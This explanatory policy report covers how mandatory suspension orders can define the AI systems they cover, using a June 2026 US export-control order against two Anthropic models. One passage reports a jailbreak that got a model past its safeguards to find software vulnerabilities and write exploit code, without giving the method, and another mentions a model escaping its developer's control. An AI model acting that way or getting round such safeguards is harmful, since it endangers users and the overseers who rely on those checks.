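# How a mandatory suspension order can define the AI systems it covers

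## What must a suspension order define?

A suspension order is a binding government order to temporarily stop developing, offering or using specified AI systems. Few governments have a power written for this purpose. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to technical standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Four of the seven block a service or a use of it, and only one provision, in the European Union's AI Act, covers the underlying general-purpose models. The United States has no statute written for this purpose, but in June 2026 its government used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company then withdrew both for all users. Several bills now before Congress would create a dedicated suspension power.

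A suspension order has to define which systems it covers, but AI products have no obvious boundaries. One trained network can be part of dozens of products from different companies. Its owner can copy it in minutes, alter it slightly and rename it.

### One model and the products built on it

Suppose a company called Alder builds a model called Heron. Its engineers start with an architecture, a fixed sequence of calculations that turns input text into output text. The calculations contain 400 billion adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random at first, so the output is gibberish. To train Heron, the engineers run trillions of words of text through it, measure how far each predicted word is from the real one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).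 Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. If training Heron took 3 × 10^26 operations, its training compute is three times the threshold in California's and New York's AI safety laws and thirty times the threshold in the EU's.

The weights normally stay fixed after training. Stored at two bytes each, they take up a file of about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

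Users can't chat with a file of weights alone, so to sell Heron, Alder adds an interface, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), filters that block dangerous requests, and tools such as a web browser. Together, the weights and these additions form a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no consistent boundary between "model" and "system". They propose defining a model as the trained weights plus the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models plus an interface and whatever connects the parts. Under these definitions, the system prompt and any database the product consults while answering are outside the model. Filters are harder to classify because some are themselves small trained networks.

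How an order defines the system it covers determines what has to stop running. Alder sells a chat app, a coding agent, and an API, a paid connection through which other firms, including a maker of hospital record-keeping software, send requests to Heron from their own software. An order against the chat app would leave the same weights running in the coding agent and the hospital software, while an order against Heron would stop its use in all of them. Italy's data protection authority issued something like the narrower order in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model all along. Sexton describes the opposite gap, in which rules written for models do not cover agent products such as OpenAI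 Codex because those products are systems.

Models can also change after training. A bank can fine-tune Heron by training it further on the bank's own documents, which changes the weights and usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. An engineer can compress Heron by rounding or deleting some of its weights, or merge it with another model by blending their weights. Each of these produces a modified model. In distillation, a rival instead trains its own network on Heron's answers to several million questions sent through the API. The distilled model can learn to do much of what Heron does without sharing any of its weights.

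All this gets harder to contain if Alder publishes the file, making Heron an open-weight model. Anyone can then download, copy and fine-tune it, and Alder cannot recall the copies. An order addressed to Alder would not stop other people from using theirs.

### Systems, acts, persons and time

A suspension order must define which systems it covers, which acts must stop, which persons it binds and how long it lasts. This list adapts *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019), which divides a regulation's scope into what it covers, whom it covers, where it applies and when. A suspension order has to specify both systems and acts, so "what" becomes two items. "Where" is left out because it mostly follows from the limits of the issuing government's jurisdiction.

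A government can restrict training, release or internal use without restricting the other two. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates limits on training, on post-training (later adjustment of a model that already works) and on inference (running a finished model). Once a dangerous model exists, a ban on training comes too late for that model, and only limits on inference help. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime that prohibits training above a compute threshold but lets everyone keep running existing models, on the ground that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

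An order can easily leave out internal use. If it forbids Alder to "offer" Heron, Alder can still run thousands of copies in its own data centers, writing code and doing research. Whether the order should cover those copies depends on the danger it is meant to address. A model that only Alder's staff can reach is a much smaller worry if officials fear that criminals will use Heron to break into computers, but it is a serious one if they fear that Heron will escape Alder's control.

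An order can bind Alder alone, or also its subsidiaries, the cloud company whose machines Alder rents, and customers who hold copies of the weights. It can also single out certain users, as the June 2026 directive did with foreign nationals. The order can end on a set date or when Alder meets a condition, such as repairing a filter. A longer order needs a better definition of the systems it covers. A definition that fits this month's products may be enough for a two-week order, but over a year officials will have to apply it to models that didn't exist when they wrote it.

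### The class in the statute and the target of the order

A statute usually defines a covered class, meaning every model the regulator may act against, and an order made under it identifies a target within that class. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require each emergency order to identify the developer and the model or models it stops.

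The definitions of the class and the target can tolerate different errors. Membership of the class doesn't suspend anything. It puts companies on notice that they could receive an order, and it limits what the regulator may do, so the class can be defined roughly as long as it is wide enough. If it is too narrow, officials may have excellent evidence about a dangerous model but no authority over it. The definition of the target, by contrast, directly affects real products. Some proposals merge the two definitions. *The Closing Window* describes a regime that prohibits every training run above a threshold. No official later examines the particular model, so the threshold alone determines what is prohibited.

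### Six ways to draw the line

An order or a statute can define the systems it covers on six bases:

- It can name the models, as in "Heron and Heron Mini".
- It can set an amount of training compute and cover every model above it.
- It can describe a capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, and cover every model that shows it in tests.
- It can follow descent and cover whatever anyone has made from Heron, by altering its weights or by training on its outputs.
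- It can cover the developer, meaning all the models of a given company or of companies above a given size. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors this basis for regulation generally, because a fixed line around advanced models takes in more and smaller firms as the technology moves on.
- It can cover a use, such as running a power grid, whichever model does the work.

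Drafters can also combine several of these elements. Joining them with "or" widens the class of covered models, while "and" narrows it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates this with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so that it would also catch later models that needed less computing power. The final version dropped that alternative and covered models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so that cheap models would drop out as computing prices fell. The AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress also requires two elements together, more than $100 million of computing power and at least $500 million in annual revenue,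 according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Schuett generally prefers combinations because each added element lets drafters match the definition more closely to the risk.

### Tests for a good definition

Schuett draws six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law and from good legislative practice. A definition must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He finds that the term "artificial intelligence" does not meet the most important of these, so he advises regulators to define the causes of the risk instead. The requirements can be adapted to a suspension as five tests.

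A definition should track the risk. It is over-inclusive if it covers systems that do not pose the danger and under-inclusive if it misses systems that do, and one definition can easily be both. A compute threshold might cover a very large model that is bad at hacking and miss a small one that a specialist has tuned for it. The Institute for Law & AI explains that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. Some mismatch is unavoidable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes every useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

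The definition should also resist circumvention. Schuett's list has no separate entry for this, perhaps because it asks how a definition classifies systems as they are, and a company facing a suspension has a strong incentive to change its system to escape the order. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a model with frontier capabilities below a training-compute threshold. They include reusing parts of existing models and using more compute when the model answers instead of when it learns. A definition is harder to circumvent when escaping it costs more. Renaming a model is free, but retraining one from scratch can cost a hundred million dollars, and a company would hesitate to spend that to avoid an order that lapses in three months.

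Clarity is partly a constitutional requirement in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law is void if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Sun and colleagues offer a more practical drafting standard, that a decision-maker without technical training should be able to tell from the text alone whether something is covered.

Someone also has to be able to check quickly whether a system meets the definition. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody can fully measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and good tests are hard to build even then. That is an inconvenience for an ordinary rule, but in an emergency, a definition that takes three weeks of testing to apply forces officials to wait or guess.

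Finally, officials must be able to update the definition. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the measure itself eventually became outdated, and the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. Congress amends statutes slowly. Agencies can change their own rules faster, but public notice and comment still usually takes several months to several years unless they show good cause to skip it. Another option is a definition that updates automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best system's. But whether that definition covers Alder's systems depends on what its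 competitors release, which makes it harder to check.

Defining the covered systems repeatedly involves a trade-off between how easily a measure can be verified and how closely it tracks the danger. Compute is the easiest of the common measures to verify, but it is the least directly related to danger. Risk itself would be the ideal measure, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

### Why a suspension needs more precision than a reporting duty

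Most existing definitions of advanced AI come from laws that require companies to publish, test or report. Mistakes about which systems are covered do more harm in a suspension order. If a reporting law wrongly covers Heron, Alder's staff spend some weeks on an unnecessary report. If a suspension order wrongly covers Heron, the hospitals, which had no part in the dispute, lose their record-keeping software that afternoon. A model wrongly left out of a reporting law goes undocumented for a while, but one wrongly left out of a suspension order keeps running and may well gain the customers of the product that stopped.

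Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider compute a good initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but a bad basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead. They would base fast responses, such as pausing, on capabilities. A compute-based definition borrowed from a reporting law may therefore be adequate for defining the class of systems a statute covers, but unfit for identifying which systems an order suspends.

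An emergency order also leaves less time to correct a mistake. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a change to the compute threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, but an emergency order takes effect once it is formally delivered to the developer. A provisional order can then last up to 45 days. The developer can ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but courts may review the order in that time only on constitutional grounds. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, so a company unsure whether an order covers a product will probably turn the product off. Vague wording therefore tends to stop more than intended.

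A precise definition can still be broad. "Heron, and every model that Alder has made by altering Heron's weights" covers far more than "Heron" does, and Alder's engineers could list the covered models from their own records. "Heron and similar models" may cover no more than that, but the engineers would have to guess which models count as similar.

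## What happens when an order names the models?

A list of names is the simplest precise definition a drafter can write. The US government used one in June 2026 to cover two Anthropic models that had come out three days earlier.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. In its launch post, the company described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation. If a request involved hacking, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 came without the hacking safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

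At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, summarized the letter as an order to suspend access to the two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

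### The terms of the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can send one to tell a single company that it now needs a license for some export. BIS does not have to propose a rule or take public comment first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

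*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, analyzes the two legal grounds the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

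Lutnick named the models in two slightly different ways. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes a license requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The operative sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), omits the number 5 and covers "the Mythos or Fable models".

The letter took its list of restricted acts from export law. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a license to send the models out of the United States, move them from one foreign country to another, transfer them within a foreign country, or release them to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the last a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. The letter restricted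 only distribution, so it did not stop Anthropic from training the models further or letting its American staff run them.

A "foreign person" was roughly anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States. The requirement had no end date or condition for ending it, and would last until BIS sent another letter.

### Why a limit on foreigners shut out everyone

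Under the order, customers in the United States who were citizens or permanent residents could have kept using both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer working in Texas also counted as a foreign person.

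Business customers made the problem worse. If an American company had connected Fable 5 to its sales software or an automated coding agent, Anthropic would see requests from the company's account without learning who was behind each one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a deemed export could occur even if a foreign employee used the model only through a tool that sent it requests automatically.

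Anthropic knew at once which two products to turn off, so the definition of the models did not cause the general shutdown. The definition of the persons was also reasonably clear in law, but nobody could apply it to a mass-market service on a Friday evening.

The government first corrected the order by adding a second list, of organizations. On June 26 Lutnick sent a letter that dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 where the recipient was an organization listed in an annex, a foreign employee of one, or a foreign employee of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms. Checking whether a customer is on a list is much easier than checking the citizenship of each user. Rozenshtein had warned on June 15 that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, and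 the exemption for Anthropic's staff fixed that problem.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first, to users the government had approved, while Fable 5 stayed off. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations and the scope of the restrictions on what he now called the "Covered Models".

He ended the restrictions on June 30. The letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the license requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models". Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

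### The government's reasons and its critics

The first letter gave no technical explanation. The dispute had begun with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

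David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official similarly told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also confirmed that other agencies had not conducted a review, and said the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

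Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing unusual. It tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of these tests, but they matter for judging the order's definition because Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout.

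The letter did not specify which danger the order was meant to address, so outsiders could not check whether it named the right models. If the danger was the behavior in the Amazon report, the order missed most of the models that could produce it. The two names were a good match if officials were worried about the much stronger hacking ability behind Fable 5's safeguards, since Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model.

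In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the capability was unique to one model, whether unrestricted open-weight models had it too, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked what criteria would end the restriction. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts separately urged Lutnick to lift the restriction.

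Some critics suspected that the order's real target was Anthropic itself. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, the Secretary of Defense celebrated the new controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Rozenshtein mentions these facts without concluding that the order was a punishment. An order that only names models leaves the question open, because officials can write it without stating a rule that would also apply to a competitor.

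Mayer Brown suggests that, instead of naming models, BIS could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them as a control in an existing holding category for new technologies. Every developer would then know which models the control covered. This would take longer than naming two models in a letter, because officials would first have to decide what made those models dangerous.

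### What the names left open

Lutnick's letter did not specify what part of Fable 5 it controlled. Rozenshtein says it could have been the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, or any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would have affected hardly anyone except some of Anthropic's foreign employees.

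Anthropic read the letter as covering access, but it's doubtful that export law extends that far. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the power. The government might answer that giving a rival access amounts to handing over the technology, because the rival can distill the model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this weak, because the regulations exclude object code (the version of a program that computers run) from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code (the version that programmers write). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

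The names were also inexact. Glasswing members had been using an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, since April. Anthropic called it the first "Mythos-class" model, so the phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could plausibly include it. The Council on Foreign Relations newsletter *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* described the order as covering "Mythos class" models. But The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos had confirmed they still had Mythos Preview. The longer wording, which includes the number 5, supports the narrower reading that excludes Mythos Preview.

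On that reading, the order stopped Mythos 5 but left the preview running, although it was almost as capable. Anthropic had told Glasswing members that they would find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the preview in most cases. The members were vetted, which limits the danger, but Mythos 5 had also been restricted to vetted users.

When the letter arrived, Anthropic was planning to give selected biology researchers a third version of the same model, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the hacking safeguards still on. The launch post describes this version in one place as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed and in another as a form of Mythos 5. The difference had no effect at first because the order named both models. It would have mattered after June 26, when foreign staff of an approved organization could use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed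 one for Fable 5.

### New versions, new names and resellers' labels

Naming the models worked well as an emergency measure. Lutnick didn't need tests or a threshold, and Anthropic didn't have to ask which products he meant. Problems come later, because the list doesn't change as the products do.

Version numbers follow no common rule. Suppose an order names "Heron 1". Alder could attach a new system prompt to the same weights and call the result Heron 2, or train a new network and call it Heron 1.1. Read literally, the order would not cover Heron 2, even though it is the same model, and might cover Heron 1.1, which is a different one. Naming "the Heron models" would cover both, but also a small, harmless Heron that Alder released the following spring. A system can also keep its name after changing in the one respect that matters to the dispute. Fable 5 came back on July 1 under its old name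 with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases.

Only renaming a model is the easiest case to judge and probably the least tempting for a large company. If Alder sold Heron's weights under the name "Osprey" the day after an order against Heron, a court would probably treat the two as the same product, and Alder would risk heavy penalties. But officials would still have to discover that Osprey was Heron, and from outside they would see only its answers.

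Cloud companies also use their own labels for the models they resell. Customers could reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic, and a customer's own software may refer to a model by an alias. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that might still lead to either model. The underlying model is the same under any label, but if an order lists only trade names, each customer has to work out which labels refer to the models it covers.

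Renaming a model matters less when officials can amend the list quickly. BIS could have added a renamed model with another letter, perhaps the same day. California had a much harder time with a renamed gun because its list was in a statute.

California's 1989 assault weapons law banned a list of firearms by make and model. One was the TEC-9, a semiautomatic pistol made by the Florida company Navegar, which then sold a nearly identical pistol as the TEC-DC9. In 1993 a gunman carrying Navegar pistols killed eight people in a San Francisco office tower. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Navegar, but the California Supreme Court ruled for the company in *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001) because a state statute at the time shielded gun makers from such claims. The gunman had bought the pistols in Nevada, where California's list did not apply, so the shooting doesn't prove that the new name defeated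 the ban. The renaming does show how easily a manufacturer can sell nearly the same product under a name that isn't on the list.

The 1989 law partly addressed this by allowing the attorney general to ask a court to add a weapon that had been "redesigned, renamed, or renumbered", but each weapon needed its own proceeding. In 1999 the legislature added a definition by features. It covered any semiautomatic pistol that accepts a detachable magazine and has at least one of four other features, including a threaded barrel and a magazine that fits somewhere other than the grip. The TEC-DC9 has both of those features, so it qualifies under any name. Lawmakers kept the old list alongside the new definition and declared that they had always meant to ban assault weapons regardless of name, model number or manufacturer.

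### Could a hash replace the name?

An order could identify a model by a cryptographic hash instead of a trade name. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number. If an order listed the hash of Heron's weights, an inspector who found a file in a data center could compute its hash and tell whether it was an exact copy, whatever Alder called it. The government could publish the hash without revealing the weights.

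A hash identifies only one exact file. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes a single bit, and the hash then begins with 185f8db3. Heron's 800-gigabyte file contains 6.4 trillion bits. If an engineer flips the last bit of one weight, that weight typically changes by less than one percent and the other 399,999,999,999 stay the same. No user would notice, but the new hash would look unrelated to the old one. An order that listed only the old hash would not cover the altered file.

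An engineer can even change the file without changing what the model does. In a simple part of a network, one layer turns an input *x* into a set of intermediate values, σ(W₁x), and the next layer multiplies these by W₂. Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a fixed function applied to each value separately. Suppose the engineer shuffles the rows of W₁, which puts the intermediate values in a different order, and then shuffles the columns of W₂ to match. If P stands for the shuffle and P⁻¹ for its reversal, then

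W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

Reordering the intermediate values in a layer leaves the model's output the same, apart from tiny rounding differences, but changes the file and its hash. A layer with 10,000 such values can be reordered in 10,000! ways, a number with more than 35,000 digits, so no list of forbidden hashes could cover them all.

This can happen even when nobody is trying to evade an order. Developers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, or save them in different formats for different chips, and each version has its own hash. Fine-tuning also changes the hash. Whether an order should cover these altered models is a separate question from how to identify the original.

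A hash of the weights also does not cover the rest of the system. The June dispute was about safeguards, and the repair that ended it was an improved classifier, which is a separate AI system. The main model's weights, and therefore their hash, could have stayed the same. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared identical weights, an order that identified models by hash could not have distinguished between them on June 26.

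Hashes are still useful for narrower purposes. They can identify an exact copy of a stolen or published file. An order could also require Alder to preserve the weights as they were when it received the order and give officials the hash. If a dispute later arose over whether another model was Heron, officials could use the hash to detect whether Alder had substituted a different file for the original. They would still need some assurance that the file Alder hashed was the one its servers were running.

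### A registry number or a fixed moment

A registry entry would keep identifying a model through more changes than a hash would. Before releasing Heron, Alder would file a record listing the training run that produced it, the hashes of its weights, its API identifiers and the labels under which cloud companies sell it. The regulator would assign the record a number, which an order would cite. If Alder renamed or compressed the model, it would update the record, and the number would stay the same. Leaving a reseller's label out of the record could itself be an offense.

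This only works if the rules specify when a change requires a new number. If Alder could register every small update as a new model, it could get a new number and avoid the suspension as easily as Navegar dropped the name TEC-9. The registry also has to exist before the emergency, and it will not contain a model that its developer never declared.

Without a registry, an order can still avoid depending on a brand name by specifying a model as it exists at a particular moment. Developers reached Fable 5 through the API under the identifier "claude-fable-5". Lutnick could have covered the model that was answering requests to that identifier when Anthropic received the letter, under any name and through any seller. Anthropic could have identified that model from its own records as quickly as it found the two trade names. But if Anthropic had fine-tuned the model the next morning, the order would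 have needed further wording to cover the new version.

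## Can training compute mark out the covered models?

A training-compute threshold covers even models that developers haven't announced, while a list of names covers only models that officials know about. Most frontier AI laws use a compute threshold to define which models they cover.

### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute from two numbers in their own records, the model's weights and its training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They multiply the two together and then by six:

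C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations.

Suppose Alder trains a second model, Kestrel, which has 400 billion weights like Heron but learns from only 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

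6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

which is 4 percent short of 10^26.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula and another based on hardware. The second multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission assumes Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that in practice. On those assumptions, training Kestrel would take 25,000 chips 90 days, so an inspector could check Alder's estimate against its cloud bills.

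The first formula works only if a model uses all its weights for every token, and many recent models use a small fraction. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if P counts only the weights in use, and 6 × 10^25, about eighteen times as many, if P counts all of them. The smaller figure is much closer to the number of operations the chips performed, but an order that copied the formula without explaining P would invite a dispute over which weights to count.

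Estimates also have a margin of error. The Commission accepts any estimate the developer believes is accurate within 30 percent, partly because developers may have to make it before training ends. For Kestrel, that range runs from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. A suspension order would need a rule for models this close to the threshold.

### Does later training count?

After the original run, Alder improves Kestrel with reinforcement learning. The model attempts millions of math and programming problems, software grades the attempts, and engineers adjust the weights to make successful answers more likely. Suppose this takes another 5 × 10^24 operations, about 5 percent of the original run. The total is now 1.01 × 10^26, which puts Kestrel above the line only if the order counts later training.

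Drafters have differed on whether training after the original run counts toward the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would count the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" by the developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded by the Trump administration, introduced the 10^26 threshold but left this question open, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). California's vetoed SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold, so it would not have covered Kestrel.

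There are practical reasons not to count all later training. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They would count later training only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original run's compute, which would again leave Kestrel out.

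A rule that counts reinforcement learning still has to specify which of its operations count. Suppose Kestrel writes 5 trillion tokens of attempted answers. Writing takes two operations per weight for each token, or 4 × 10^24 in all. Alder then keeps the best 400 billion tokens and trains on them at six operations per weight for each token, which takes about 1 × 10^24 more. Kestrel's total crosses 10^26 if the rule counts both steps, but stays at 9.7 × 10^25 if it counts only the operations that adjusted the weights. The European Commission would include both, because it counts the compute used to produce private machine-written training data even when the developer discards most of that data. The FRONTIER Act does not go into this detail.

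### The thresholds in force and proposed

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Safety and reporting duties |
| US Treasury rule on investment in China | 10^25 | Ban on certain US investments in the developer |
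| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Safety duties and possible emergency orders |
| Proposed international agreements | 10^24 to 10^27 | Ban on training |

California, New York and Illinois now use the same training-compute threshold. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's law originally covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and models distilled from them. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the compute threshold, which no model on the market had crossed when the Biden administration chose it in 2023.

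In the EU, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to be covered. Its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. The American thresholds have no such exceptions.

None of the laws in the table bans a model for crossing a threshold. The Treasury rule comes closest, but it restricts investors. According to *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn), the rule also sets a lower threshold, 10^24 operations, for systems trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model can be dangerous in biology.

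Some proposals for international agreements include outright bans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The strictest would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, while the two most permissive would prohibit it above 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher. The strictest also separately limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, and Kestrel's reinforcement learning would exceed that by a factor of fifty.

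Compute alone would also cover specialized models that nobody means to regulate. The European Commission gives two examples, a weather model and a chess program, each trained with 10^24 operations. Both exceed its 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models but don't qualify because they can do only one kind of task. The FRONTIER Act similarly covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. An order that used a compute threshold without those conditions could shut down a weather service.

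### What compute is good for

Developers can estimate compute in advance because they have to reserve the chips, so the AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. Compute is therefore especially useful for an order against training, since officials can find out how many chips Alder has booked and for how long.

A developer also can't reduce the training compute of a model that already exists. Unless Alder had a smaller model ready to replace Heron, it would have to train a new one, and that would probably take longer than the 45 days a provisional order can last under the House bill.

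A threshold also reassures most AI developers that an order does not cover them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, has a database of more than 3,700 models. In mid-2025, it could identify only 33 that had probably used at least 10^25 operations. A university lab or a small software company can tell without legal advice that its own model is below 10^26.

Outsiders would find the figure much harder to check. When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It estimated that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range with the American threshold in the middle. Officials enforcing a suspension would therefore need the developer's records.

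Compute also reveals nothing about safeguards, so a threshold could not have separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

### Strong models below the line

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would halve three times in two years, so a new model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the American threshold, could match a two-year-old model trained with 10^26.

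That rate is an average over very different inventions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. A regulator therefore could not halve the threshold every eight months and expect it to keep covering equally capable models.

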